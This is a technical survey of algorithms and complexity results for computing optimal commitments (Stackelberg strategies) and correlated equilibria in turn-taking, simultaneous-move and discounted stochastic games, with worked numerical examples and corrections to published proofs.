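Bošanský and colleagues studied finite two-player games with payoffs only at the end. The table combines their results with those of Letchford and Conitzer. A mixed commitment lets the leader randomise separately in each state. On a graph, the leader's choice depends only on the current state.

| Game | Deterministic | Mixed | With signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking tree, no chance moves | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
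| Turn-taking tree, chance moves | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | polynomial |
| Turn-taking graph, no chance moves | polynomial | NP-hard | left open |
| Turn-taking graph, chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard | left open |
| Tree with simultaneous moves, no chance moves | not covered | NP-hard | polynomial |

Deterministic commitment is easy on a graph without chance moves because the leader only has to choose one path to one final outcome. The follower stays on the path if, at each of their moves, the outcome gives them at least the punishment value of every alternative. The algorithm computes the punishment values and then finds, for each final outcome, the path that requires the lowest follower payoff to prevent deviation. Among the outcomes that give the follower at least the required payoff, it picks the best for the leader. The method still works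 when paths share states, because a follower who deviates and then rejoins the chosen path reaches the same outcome and gains nothing.

Mixed commitment is harder on such graphs, partly because the leader can use randomisation to replace chance moves. Letchford gives a construction that produces three equally likely outcomes:

1. The follower stops with payoffs of (0, 2/3) or continues.
2. The leader stops with payoffs of (1/3, 1) or continues.
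3. The follower stops with payoffs of (0, 1/2) or continues.
4. The leader chooses between (2/9, 1) and (1, 0).

The leader gets nothing if the follower stops. To keep the follower going at the third step, the leader must choose (2/9, 1) with probability at least 1/2 at the fourth step. The third step is then worth 1/2 to the follower, so the leader must stop with probability at least 1/3 at the second step to keep the follower going at the first step. The leader does best by using exactly these minimums, and each of the leader's three outcomes then occurs with probability 1/3.

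A longer version of this construction can select the clauses of a formula at random. The clauses share a state for each variable, as in the 3SAT reduction, so mixed commitment on a graph is NP-hard. With three players, the construction can select knapsack items instead, and mixed commitment is NP-hard even on a tree.

With simultaneous moves, the leader's own random choice can also replace a chance move. In the proof by Bošanský and colleagues, the leader picks one of N knapsack items while the follower either plays along or bets on which item the leader picked. If the leader favours any item, betting becomes profitable, so the leader has to choose uniformly.

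### Why signals help on trees

Signals make all the two-player tree problems in the table solvable in polynomial time. Bošanský and colleagues give an example in which the follower can quit with a payoff of 2 or continue. If the follower continues, the leader can arrange payoffs of either (2, 1) or (1, 3), with the leader's payoff listed first. The follower would quit rather than accept the first, so without signals the leader can get only 1. With signals, the leader can toss a fair coin after the follower continues and recommend one of the two outcomes. The follower then expects 2, which is just enough to continue, and the leader expects 1.5.

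For turn-taking trees, the algorithm computes the set of payoff pairs that the leader can arrange from each node, starting at the end of the game:

- At a final node, the set contains only that node's payoffs.
- At a leader's node, it contains all averages of payoff pairs from the next nodes.
- At a follower's node, the algorithm first removes from each next node's set every pair that gives the follower less than the punishment value of some alternative. It then takes all averages of the remaining pairs.
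- At a chance node, it averages one pair from each next node, weighted by the probabilities of the moves.

These are achievable sets without the leader's incentive constraints. They are easy to store exactly because the sets at any one level of the tree have, in total, at most as many corners as the tree has final nodes. The running time is proportional to the number of decision nodes times the number of final nodes.

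With simultaneous moves, a single linear program finds the best commitment. Its unknowns include δ(a, b), the probability of reaching the node that follows the leader's action a and the follower's action b. Let v(a, b) be the follower's expected payoff from that node multiplied by δ(a, b), and let p(a, b′) be the punishment value at the node that follows a and b′. The follower obeys a recommendation b if

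Σ v(a, b) ≥ Σ δ(a, b) · p(a, b′) for every alternative b′,

where both sums run over the leader's actions. Backward induction supplies the punishment values in advance, so the constraint is linear.

These results don't extend to games with several followers. Bošanský and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that finding an optimal commitment with signals is NP-hard on game trees with three or more players, even without chance moves. In one-shot games, by contrast, signals make the problem easy for any number of players.

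### Approximating commitments without signals

Bošanský and colleagues give fully polynomial-time approximation schemes for turn-taking trees with chance moves, whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε. Their method resembles the classic approximation scheme for knapsack. It builds a table for each node that lists rounded payoffs for the leader and, with each one, the highest payoff the leader can offer the follower at the same time.

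The algorithm rounds only the leader's payoffs, because rounding the follower's could change which action the follower prefers and therefore how the rest of the game is played. At a follower's node, the algorithm keeps an offer only if it gives the follower at least the punishment value of the alternative. At a leader's node, it considers mixtures of the offers from the next nodes. Each level of the tree adds at most one rounding unit of error.

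To guarantee the leader a payoff within ε of the optimum, each table needs about HU/ε entries, where H is the height of the tree and U is the range of the leader's payoffs. With U = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 entries. Filling a table then takes at most about 100³ = 1,000,000 operations for mixed commitments and 100² = 10,000 for deterministic ones. The follower's reply to the resulting strategy is exactly optimal.

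Bošanský and colleagues found no such scheme for mixed commitments on trees with simultaneous moves, and they conjecture that none exists.

### Signals on graphs

An earlier version of the paper also stated that finding an optimal commitment with signals is NP-hard for games on graphs. Bošanský and colleagues withdrew the theorem after finding an error in the proof and now describe the problem as open, although they still refer to the hardness result in their closing discussion. For games on graphs, they considered only leaders without memory. If the recommendations may depend on history, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues solves turn-taking games on graphs in polynomial time, even with chance moves.

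## Turn-taking games: exact optimal commitment and near-optimal correlated equilibria

Zhang and colleagues study two-player turn-taking games that end after finitely many steps, with or without chance moves. The input is a graph with n states and m actions per state. Play only moves from lower-numbered states to higher-numbered ones and ends at state n. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, and every number in the input has at most L bits. Their algorithm finds an optimal commitment with step-by-step recommendations (an SEFCE) in time polynomial in n, m and L. It builds on an algorithm from Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer's *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) for a follower whose only decision is whether to quit.

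The leader's strategy may depend on the whole history. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) notes that most earlier work on graphs looked for strategies without memory, and that hardness proofs rely on this restriction.

The timing of the recommendations matters too, because the problem is NP-hard if the mediator reveals the whole plan at the start. In the knapsack game with weights 3 and 2 and a limit of 4, the leader could enforce the first item two-thirds of the time because the follower had to decide whether to play before knowing if the leader would enforce it. A follower who knew in advance that the leader would enforce both items would quit, because they would expect to lose 5 by playing.

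### Threats that cost nothing

The algorithm needs to consider only commitments in which the leader responds to any deviation by holding the follower's payoff as low as possible from then on. In any commitment that the follower has no reason to disobey, the leader can replace the existing responses to deviations with this punishment. Both players' payoffs stay the same, because play never reaches the punishment if the follower obeys. The follower still has no reason to disobey, because no deviation earns the follower more than it did before.

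After a deviation, the game is effectively zero-sum, so backward induction gives the follower's punishment value p(s) in every state s. In states where the follower acts, p(s) is the maximum of r₂(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′) over the follower's actions a.

### Planning with a minimum payoff

A follower who disobeys in state s can get at most p(s), whatever the mediator recommended and however play reached s. The follower will therefore obey a recommendation if

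the follower's expected total from s onwards, given the history and the recommendation, is at least p(s).

(The maximum in p(s) includes the recommended action itself, but this adds no restriction. If that action attains the maximum and the condition holds in all later states, obeying already gives the follower at least p(s).)

The leader can now plan for both players, choosing every action to maximise its own expected payoff while giving the follower at least p(s) in each follower state s. These minimums are fixed numbers, available before planning starts.

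Here the condition on the follower's payoff has to hold whenever play reaches a follower state, and the best strategy may depend on the history. If the only condition were a minimum on the follower's total payoff from the start, linear programming would solve the problem and an optimal strategy would need no memory, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

In this game, the leader and the follower each make one decision. The follower chooses Out, which pays (0, 1) (leader's payoff first), or In. After In, the leader chooses X, which pays (3, 0), or Y, which pays (1, 2). Without commitment, the leader would choose X, so the follower chooses Out and the payoffs are (0, 1).

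A leader who can commit threatens X, which would give the follower 0 after In. The follower can get 1 by staying Out, so the follower's minimum is 1. Mixtures of X and Y give all the payoffs on the line from (3, 0) to (1, 2). On this line, the leader's best point that gives the follower at least 1 is (2, 1), which the leader reaches by playing X and Y with probability 1/2 each. The follower is then indifferent and chooses In, since ties go in the leader's favour.

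The leader gets 2 instead of 0. A leader who could not randomise would have to commit to Y and would get only 1. The follower must choose before learning the result of the coin toss. If the follower knew the result first, they would choose In only when it was Y, and the leader's expected payoff would be 1/2.

### Frontier curves

In a larger game, the leader has to make this trade-off at many states at once. The algorithm represents the trade-off with a frontier curve for each pair of a state s and an action a. With the leader's payoff on the horizontal axis and the follower's on the vertical axis, the curve for (s, a) is the upper right boundary of the payoffs that the players can get after a in s, if the leader gives the follower at least its minimum in all later states. The algorithm doesn't impose the minimum in s itself when it computes the curve, because it needs points on both sides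 of that minimum to find where the follower gets exactly the minimum.

Each action needs its own curve because the follower knows which action the mediator recommended. Suppose the minimum is 1, and obeying is worth 0 to the follower after one recommendation and 2 after another. If the mediator makes each recommendation half the time, obeying is worth 1 on average, but the follower will still disobey the first recommendation.

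The curves are concave because the mediator can toss a coin to choose between any two commitments that respect all the later minimums, and keep the result secret. The follower may learn something about the result from later recommendations, which changes the weights it gives to the two commitments. But its expected payoff is still a weighted average of two numbers that are both at least p(s′), so the average is at least p(s′) too.

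Each curve consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. On a game tree, an algorithm can store all the corners, since there are never more corners than final nodes. Zhang and colleagues point out that on a graph a curve may have exponentially many pieces, although an optimal strategy uses only polynomially many corners. The algorithm for graphs therefore computes only the corners it needs.

### Evaluating a curve in one direction

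A direction is a pair of weights (w, 1 − w) for the leader's and the follower's payoffs. Evaluating a curve in that direction means finding the point on it with the highest weighted sum, or score. For the pair (s, a), the algorithm does this as follows:

1. For every later state s′ and action a′, evaluate the curve for (s′, a′) in the same direction.
2. If the follower acts in s′ and the resulting point gives the follower less than p(s′), replace it with the curve's binding point, where the follower gets exactly p(s′).
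3. In each state s′, keep the action whose point has the highest score.
4. Average the points that remain, weighted by the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and add the rewards for a in s.

The replacement in step 2 is correct because the curve is concave. The score can only fall as we move along the curve away from its best point, so the best allowed point is the first one that meets the minimum. If no point on an action's curve meets the minimum, the mediator can never recommend that action, and the algorithm gives it a payoff so low that step 3 never selects it.

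### Searching for the binding point

Step 2 needs the binding point for every action in every follower state. The algorithm finds it by binary search over directions. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best point moves along the curve from the follower's favourite end to the leader's, and the follower's payoff never rises. For a pair (s, a), the search works as follows:

1. Evaluate the curve at w = 0 and w = 1. If even the point at w = 0 gives the follower less than p(s), the action is unusable. If the point at w = 1 already meets the minimum, keep it, because no other point is better for the leader.
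2. Otherwise, evaluate the curve at the midpoint of the two directions. The midpoint replaces the left direction if its point meets the minimum, and the right direction if it does not.
3. Repeat step 2 until the two directions are so close that their points must be neighbouring corners.
4. Take the weighted average of these two corners that gives the follower exactly p(s).

In the small game, X scores 3w and Y scores w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w, so the best point changes from Y to X as w rises past 1/2. The search closes in on w = 1/2, with Y = (1, 2) best just below it and X = (3, 0) best just above. Averaging the two points equally gives the binding point (2, 1).

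The three-state game that showed why the timing of signals matters takes two rounds of this calculation. The follower can end the game in S with (0, 2) or in F with (2, 1). Otherwise, the leader chooses in C between Up, worth (0, 3), and Down, worth (0.1, 0). The leader punishes the follower most harshly in C by choosing Down, so the follower's minimum payoff is 1 in F and 2 in S. The table shows the results in the order the algorithm computes them.

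| State and action | Follower's minimum | Frontier curve | Leader's best allowed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, end | 1 | only (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| F, go to C | 1 | from (0, 3) to (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 1) |
| S, end | 2 | only (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| S, go to F | 2 | from (0, 3) to (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The last curve joins points from two different actions in F. Ending the game there scores 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w, while going to C and then Up scores 3(1 − w), so the best action in F changes at w = 1/2. To give the follower an average of 2, the two corners must be weighted equally. The leader's expected payoff is then 1, the best possible in this game.

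### Storing results

Implementing the recursion directly would be far too slow, because evaluating a pair requires evaluating every later pair. With 30 states before the end and two actions in each, evaluating one pair in the first state would take 3²⁹, or about 7 × 10¹³, evaluations. If the algorithm stores every result, it needs at most 59 evaluations for the same direction.

The number of directions also stays small. An evaluation uses a single direction for all later states, except where it uses a binding point, and the binding point of a pair is the same for every direction. The algorithm works from the last state to the first, so it has already computed all the later binding points when it needs them. Only the searches introduce new directions, and there is at most one search per pair.

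For a game with ten states, two actions per state and ten-bit numbers, the paper's stopping rule requires about 2,000 steps per search. With nine states before the end, there are at most 18 searches, so the algorithm uses at most about 36,000 directions and 650,000 evaluations. The method runs in polynomial time but is slow even for small games. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments.

A search could often stop much sooner by using FolkEgal's test. If no point scores higher than the current two in the direction where those two score equally, their weighted average is the binding point. In the three-state game, this test would succeed the first time.

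### Why the commitment is exact

The binary search gives an exact answer only if it can separate neighbouring corners in polynomially many steps. Zhang and colleagues bound the denominators of the payoffs to prove that it can.

At a corner where no minimum binds, the follower's payoffs are sums of products of numbers in the input. At a point where a minimum does bind, the follower gets exactly p(s), which is also such a sum. Each state adds at most L binary digits, so the follower's payoffs are always multiples of 2⁻ⁿᴸ.

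The leader's payoff at a binding point is an average of its values at two corners. If the follower gets y₁ at one corner and y₂ at the other, the weights are

(p(s) − y₂) / (y₁ − y₂) and (y₁ − p(s)) / (y₁ − y₂).

Dividing by y₁ − y₂ can enlarge the denominator, but by a factor of at most n · 2ⁿᴸ, because the follower's payoffs are multiples of 2⁻ⁿᴸ between 0 and n. Each division therefore adds at most about nL digits, and after polynomially many divisions the denominator still has polynomially many digits. So all the payoffs are multiples of 1/C for some integer C, which the paper bounds by 2^(n²L).

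The slope of each piece of a curve is then a fraction with denominator at most nC. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/(nC)², which is no worse than exponentially small. Since each step halves the distance between the two directions, roughly 2 log₂(nC) steps are enough to isolate the corner where the best point crosses the minimum.

The published proof counts only one division per state, as the 2022 paper does, where each state has a single curve. Here a state can have a binding point for each of its m actions, and a later average may combine several of them. Counting all these divisions multiplies the number of digits in C by at most about m. The running time is still polynomial, but the search may need to run longer than the paper specifies.

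### Reading off the strategy

The mediator doesn't need a list of instructions for every history. During play, it remembers a direction and a target point, and does the following:

1. Start with the direction (1, 0), which counts only the leader's payoff. Choose the first action whose best allowed point gives the leader the most, and make that point the target.
2. If the target is a binding point that came from a search, toss a coin with the weights of its two corners. The result selects one of the search's two final directions. Otherwise, keep the current direction.
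3. In the next state, choose the action that scores highest in this direction, after replacing points that give the follower too little. The chosen point becomes the new target. Return to step 2.
4. If the follower ever disobeys, switch permanently to the punishment.

In the three-state game, a fair coin toss decides whether the mediator tells the follower to end the game in F or to go to C, where the leader chooses Up. A leader who started in C would choose Down and get 0.1, but the direction from the coin toss weights both players' payoffs about equally, so Up scores higher. With different directions, the leader can act differently in the same state depending on how play got there, which a leader without memory can't do.

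Each search contributes two final directions, so a game with 100 states and three actions per state needs at most 601 directions. The strategy randomizes only after a target where a minimum binds, and then only between two directions.

The printed version of this procedure infers the result of the coin toss from the next action instead of storing it. This fails when both directions recommend the same next action and differ only later. Suppose the small game had an extra state between In and the leader's choice, and the leader could only wait there. Both directions would recommend waiting, and the printed procedure would always continue with the direction that leads to X, so the follower would get 0 instead of 1. Storing the selected direction, as in step 2 above, fixes this.

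An SEFCE is also useful when the leader can't send signals, since its value is an upper limit on what such a leader can achieve. Bošanský and colleagues report that algorithms that compute an SEFCE can significantly speed up the search for an optimal commitment without signals.

### Correlated equilibrium without commitment

If neither player can commit, both must be willing to follow the mediator's recommendations. Zhang and colleagues look for the EFCE that maximises a given weighted sum of the players' payoffs. As before, maximum punishment costs nothing, because the mediator can tell each player to punish the other for deviating first. The algorithm solves two zero-sum games in advance, one for each player's punishment values. Let p(s) now be the punishment value of the player who acts in s. In an ε-approximate EFCE, that player must satisfy

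expected total from obeying ≥ p(s) − ε

after every recommendation that the mediator might give. (The paper's displayed definition of an ε-best response has the sign of ε reversed, which would require obedience to beat every deviation by ε. The paper's later lemmas have the correct sign.)

In the small game, the leader can get 3 after In by choosing X, so the leader's minimum there is 3 and the mediator can't recommend Y. The follower therefore stays Out, and every EFCE gives (0, 1).

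This definition requires players to obey only while everyone else has obeyed, so threats need not be credible. Suppose player 1 can stay out of a market, for payoffs of (1, 3), or enter. If player 1 enters, player 2 can fight, for payoffs of (0, 0), or share the market, for payoffs of (2, 2). The mediator can tell player 1 to stay out and threaten that player 2 will fight, even though player 2 would rather share once player 1 has entered. Gan and Majumdar require obedience after every history, which rules this equilibrium out. The best EFCE can therefore be better than the best equilibrium under their definition. In this game, it gives player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

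### Why the best EFCE is only approximate

The recursion works as before, except that a minimum may now apply to either player's payoff. This removes the asymmetry that kept the denominators small. When a minimum binds for one player, the algorithm divides by a difference between two of that player's payoffs, which can enlarge the denominators of the other player's payoffs. If a minimum then binds for the other player, the algorithm divides by a difference between payoffs that may already have large denominators, and this can enlarge the first player's denominators.

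Suppose both players' denominators start with ten binary digits, and ignore the digits that rewards and probabilities add. If minimums bind only for player 2, player 1's denominators gain ten digits at each binding point and have 410 after 40 of them. If minimums bind for each player in turn, the denominators of one player gain as many digits as the other's currently have, so the lengths grow like the Fibonacci sequence and can reach about 2.7 billion digits after 40 binding points.

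Corners can therefore be doubly exponentially close together, and a search with polynomially many steps may fail to separate them. This doesn't prove that finding an exact optimum is hard, since another method might avoid the search. But if the optimal payoff needs exponentially many digits, no algorithm can write it out as a fraction in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is exact only for commitment, though Gan and Majumdar describe it as exact for correlated equilibria.

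For EFCEs, the algorithm stops each search when the two directions differ by less than ε/(10n²), adding up the differences in both weights. The line between the two points it has found is then almost parallel to the curve. Both players' payoffs lie between 0 and n, so no straight line between two points on the curve is longer than √2 · n. The angle between the directions is below ε/(2n²), so the approximate binding point is off by at most

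√2 · n · ε/(2n²) < ε/n.

Errors from later states carry over to earlier ones, but with n states they add up to at most ε. The algorithm lowers the minimum in state s by (n − s − 1)ε/n so that the errors from later states don't exclude a real equilibrium.

The result is (ε, ε)-optimal for the chosen weighted sum. Each search takes about log₂(20n²/ε) steps. With 50 states, that is 36 steps for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 56 for ε = 10⁻¹², so making the answer a million times more precise adds 20 steps per search. For the same gain in precision, the grid in Gan and Majumdar's algorithm would have a million times as many points along each axis.

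The theorem gives a running time polynomial in n, m and log(1/ε), but it assumes that every arithmetic operation takes constant time. If the algorithm stores its results as exact fractions, their denominators can grow as the corners' denominators do, so a practical version would have to round them. Rounding errors much smaller than ε/n should fit within the tolerance, though the published analysis doesn't include them.

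### Where simultaneous moves break the method

If the players move simultaneously, maximum punishment still has no downside, but the minimum payoff the follower needs in order to obey is no longer fixed for each state. The follower can now infer something about the leader's move from its own recommendation, and the payoff from disobeying depends on that move. In the best correlated equilibrium of chicken, a driver who hears "dare" would get 6 by disobeying, while one who hears "yield" would get 14/3. These amounts would change if the mediator used different probabilities.

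Let x(a, b) be the probability that the leader plays a and the mediator recommends b. The follower's expected payoff from playing b′ instead of b, multiplied by the probability of hearing b, is

Σ x(a, b) [ r₂(s, a, b′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b′) p(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the leader's actions a. In a turn-taking game, the leader has no action in a follower state, so the expression in brackets is the same for every recommendation and the algorithm can compute its maximum in advance. With simultaneous moves, the algorithm has to choose the probabilities x and meet the constraints that contain them at the same time.

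Storing results would also save less work with simultaneous moves. In a turn-taking game, each pair has one binding point that can be used for every direction. With simultaneous moves, the leader may have to offer the follower more after some recommendations than after others, and the best offers depend on the direction of the evaluation. Each direction could therefore lead to several new directions in later states, and the number of directions could multiply with every step.

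The linear program of Bošanský and colleagues avoids this difficulty on a game tree by using separate unknowns for every node, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the graph. Gan and Majumdar's algorithm works on the graph and allows simultaneous moves, but it stores an approximation of each state's whole payoff set, so its running time is polynomial in 1/ε rather than in log(1/ε).

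## Commitment in games that run without end

The exact algorithm for turn-taking games works backwards from the last step, so it can't solve a game that never ends. For such games, an algorithm can start with payoff sets that are too large and shrink them, as it would without commitment, except that it drops the leader's incentive constraints.

### Removing the leader's constraints

Letchford and colleagues made this change to QPACE. Its linear program for each face keeps the same objective and the same limits on payoffs, but the only incentive constraint left is the follower's. With the follower as player 2, it is

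Σ u₂(a) ≥ Σ x(a) [ r₂(s, a[2→d]) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a[2→d]) p₂(s′) ] for every recommendation c and alternative action d of the follower,

where the outer sums run over the joint actions a in which the follower's part is c. As before, x(a) is the probability of the joint action a, and u(a) is x(a) times the vector of total payoffs from a.

With two actions per player, this leaves two obedience constraints instead of four. The running time hardly changed in tests, because each program starts from the previous round's solution and needs few steps anyway.

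Commitment also makes QPACE's threats credible, since a committed leader will carry out the punishment that holds the follower to p₂(s′). The modified algorithm has the same error bounds as QPACE, and the proofs of those bounds have the same gaps.

### Choosing the equilibrium or committing

A leader has two advantages over an ordinary player. The leader can choose which equilibrium the players follow, and can also commit to actions that no equilibrium would allow. To separate the two, Letchford and colleagues computed three payoffs for the leader:

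- the payoff from the best commitment with signals;
- the payoff from the leader's best correlated equilibrium;
- the payoff from the correlated equilibrium that corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, a compromise that favours equal gains.

The first two differ by the value of committing, and the last two differ by the value of choosing the equilibrium.

They averaged results over 1,000 random games per setting. The games typically had five states, two actions per player, two possible next states after each joint action and γ = 0.9, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. As γ increased, the value of committing shrank, while the value of choosing the equilibrium stayed large. In a later summary, Letchford and colleagues conclude that most of a leader's advantage comes from choosing the equilibrium.

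They attribute this to threats becoming stronger as the future matters more. A repeated version of their first commitment example illustrates this. The payoffs at each step are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. Totals include the factor 1 − γ. The best commitment, an equal mix of Up and Down, is worth 2.5 for every γ.

Without commitment, the leader is tempted to play Up every time, because it always pays 1 more than Down. Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin to choose the leader's action, tells the follower to play Right, and switches permanently to Up and Left if the leader disobeys. A leader who hears "Down" will obey if

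(1 − γ) · 2 + γ · 2.5 ≥ (1 − γ) · 3 + γ · 1,

which means γ ≥ 0.4. Above that threshold, an ordinary equilibrium gives the leader the full 2.5 and commitment adds nothing. Below it, no threat can make the leader play Down, so the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1) and commitment is worth an extra 1.5. Choosing the equilibrium still matters when γ is high, because playing Up and Left forever remains an equilibrium and gives the leader only 1.

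The follower's payoff depended even more on who chose the equilibrium. With a low γ, the few equilibria gave both players similar payoffs, so a selfish choice by the leader did little harm. With a high γ, the leader could use threats to push the follower into much worse outcomes.

Giving each player more actions slightly reduced the relative gain from commitment in tests with γ = 0 and γ = 0.4. With more actions, the leader's payoff in its best correlated equilibrium is more likely to be close to the highest payoff it could get from any joint play.

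These averages don't contradict the examples in which commitment multiplies the leader's payoff without limit. Play in the one-shot example effectively ends after one step, so threats are useless there at any discount factor. The measured value of choosing the equilibrium also depends on the assumption that players would otherwise reach the bargaining solution.

### A mediator who also plays

Gan and Majumdar's algorithm can include a leader without changes, because their mediator can already take actions and has no incentive constraints. When there is only one other player, that player is the follower and the mediator is a leader who has full memory and can send signals.

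The payoff sets then have only two dimensions. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, each state has at most 102² = 10,404 grid points, compared with about a million when the mediator faces two players. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))².

This approximately settles the case that Letchford and colleagues left open in their hardness table. For a fixed γ, one can compute in polynomial time a commitment that brings the leader within ε of the best exact commitment, even if ε and δ shrink as one over a power of the input size. The follower may still gain up to δ by disobeying.

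It remains open whether an algorithm can run in time polynomial in log(1/ε) when players move simultaneously. An exact answer may be irrational, because when the players' interests are directly opposed, the leader can get only the value of the zero-sum game, which was (√17 − 3)/2 in the earlier example.

### A theorem withdrawn

Stationary commitments are easier to describe and carry out. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, claimed that a leader never needs any other kind. They withdrew the theorem in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* after Vincent Conitzer sent them a counterexample. Letchford and colleagues also note in their summary that stationary strategies are generally not optimal. The publisher's abstract of the first version still contains the original claim.

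With specific numbers, the counterexample works as follows:

1. In the first state, the follower can take 1, which costs the leader 100, or take nothing.
2. In the second state, the leader can make the follower lose 100 or do nothing. Neither choice affects the leader's own payoff.
3. Play then stays in a final state that pays nothing.

A stationary leader must treat the follower the same way in the second state whatever happened in the first, so the follower takes the payoff of 1. A leader who remembers one step can punish the follower only if the follower took it. With γ = 0.9, taking it would then give the follower 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so the follower takes nothing and the leader loses nothing. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the stationary leader's loss as large as we like.

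Vorobeychik and Singh identify two mistakes in their proof. They had assumed that a single commitment is best for the leader from every starting state, and had used backward induction even though a later commitment can change the follower's earlier choices.

### Computing a stationary commitment

Their programs still apply if the leader has to use a stationary strategy. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the leader plays a in state s, and let φ(s, b) be 1 if the follower plays b there and 0 otherwise. Write

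Rᵢ(s, b) = Σ π(s, a) [ rᵢ(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vᵢ(s′) ]

for player i's expected total when the follower plays b in s. With a large constant Z, the program is

maximise Σ μ(s) V₁(s)

subject to

- 0 ≤ V₂(s) − R₂(s, b) ≤ Z · (1 − φ(s, b)) for every s and b;
- V₁(s) − R₁(s, b) ≤ Z · (1 − φ(s, b)) for every s and b;
- π(s, ·) is a probability distribution and exactly one φ(s, b) equals 1 in each state.

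The first constraint makes the follower's action a best reply, since V₂(s) must be at least R₂(s, b) for every action b and equal to it for the chosen action. The second gives the leader the payoff from that action.

The program is hard to solve because it multiplies the unknown probabilities π by the unknown values V. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore also give an approximate version, in which the leader may use only K probability levels, such as 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. A variable d that is either 0 or 1 records whether the leader uses a given level. The product w = d · v can then be written as linear constraints:

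−Zd ≤ w ≤ Zd and v − Z(1 − d) ≤ w ≤ v + Z(1 − d).

If d is 0, the first pair makes w equal to 0. If d is 1, the second pair makes w equal to v.

The comparison used 100 random games with two actions per player and γ = 0.95, with K = 5 in the approximate version of the program.

| States | Program | Leader's payoff | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exact | 9.83 | 375 |
| 5 | Approximate | 10.16 | 5.3 |
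| 6 | Exact | 9.64 | 1,964 |
| 6 | Approximate | 11.26 | 24.9 |

The exact program should give the leader at least as much as the approximate one, but its solver can stop at a local optimum. The solver found a valid solution in only 80% of the games. The approximate program is much faster, though its running time also grew almost fivefold with one extra state.

Vorobeychik and Singh state a theorem that bounds the leader's loss from rounding the probabilities in a commitment, but it fails in some games. Suppose the leader plays the first of two actions with probability x, and the follower has three options, worth 3x − 1, 1 − 3x and 0 to the follower. The follower chooses the third option only if x is exactly 1/3. If that option gives the leader 1 and the others give 0, the best commitment is worth 1. A leader restricted to multiples of 1/4 gets 0, although the theorem guarantees at least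 0.75. Multiples of 1/8 or 1/16 also give 0. The proof assumes that every commitment that makes an option optimal for the follower has a rounded commitment nearby that does the same. This problem doesn't arise if the follower strictly prefers the desired response throughout a range of nearby commitments.

They also used the approximate program to plan patrols by a single boat among five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. An attacker watches the boat and can attack or wait at every step. When the attacker was more risk-averse, the best patrol was more random. This effect weakened as the discount factor approached 1, because a patient attacker could wait until the boat had moved towards one of the two most valuable targets and then safely attack elsewhere.

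Stationary commitment is much easier to compute when followers are myopic, meaning they care only about the current step. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that value or policy iteration finds the best stationary commitment in several classes of games, including those with myopic followers. Each round solves a one-shot commitment problem in every state, with leader payoffs of r₁(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) and follower payoffs of r₂(s, a, b). Since the follower's payoffs don't depend on v, the follower has the same set of best responses to each commitment in every round, and the update is a contraction for the same reason as Shapley's.

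### Memory in place of signals

A leader who remembers past play can sometimes send signals through ordinary moves. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* studies turn-taking games with payoffs only at the end. The following game is adapted from one of its examples:

1. The follower can stop with payoffs of (0, 5) or continue.
2. The leader goes through door A or door B. Both lead to the same state.
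3. The follower chooses room X or room Y.
4. The leader chooses between (3, 4) and (0, 0) in room X, or between (1, 6) and (0, 0) in room Y.

The follower will continue only if continuing is worth at least 5. A leader without memory can offer this only in room Y, and then gets 1. A leader with memory can choose the door by a fair coin toss. Both doors lead to the same place, but the choice of door shows both players the result of the toss. After door A, the leader would choose (0, 0) in room Y, so the follower goes to room X. After door B, the leader would choose (0, 0) in room X, so the follower goes to room Y. The follower's expected payoff is 5 and the leader's is 2.

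When the game has no chance moves, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an optimal commitment of this kind on any acyclic graph. The number of memory states the commitment needs grows at most linearly with the number of nodes. Most of these states record which moves the leader has recommended, and one "red flag" state records that the follower has disobeyed and triggers permanent punishment.

The result extends to graphs with cycles, provided that no final payoff is negative and both players get 0 if play never ends. The leader can then use the number of trips around a loop as a signal. Under some optimal commitment, play visits each node at most twice, so the algorithm needs to run its main calculation only twice. For games with chance moves, the knapsack construction still shows that the problem is NP-hard.

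A leader can need unlimited memory when rewards along the way are discounted, according to earlier work by Gupta and co-authors that the paper cites. For example, suppose γ = 2/3 and a leader who does not randomise pays the follower either 0 or 1 at every step. The follower stays at the start only for a discounted total of at least 1/2, and the leader wants to pay exactly that. If the leader owes r and pays d now, the amount owed from the next step on is (r − d) · 3/2. If the leader pays 0, 0 and then 1, the amount owed goes from 1/2 to 3/4, 9/8 and then 3/16. Its denominator doubles at every step, so the amount never repeats, and no finite memory can keep track of it.

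### A follower who can only quit

Commitment is simpler if the leader takes all the actions and the follower can only stay or quit. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer introduced this problem in *Planning with Participation Constraints*. The follower quits as soon as its expected total reward from then on becomes negative. The follower's fallback is always 0, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a zero-sum game to find it.

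The best commitment may nevertheless require both memory and randomisation. Suppose a game starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and both lead to state C. Passing through A costs the follower 1, while passing through B costs nothing. In C, the leader chooses between work, which pays (2, 0), and rest, which pays (0, 2). (Ignore discounting.)

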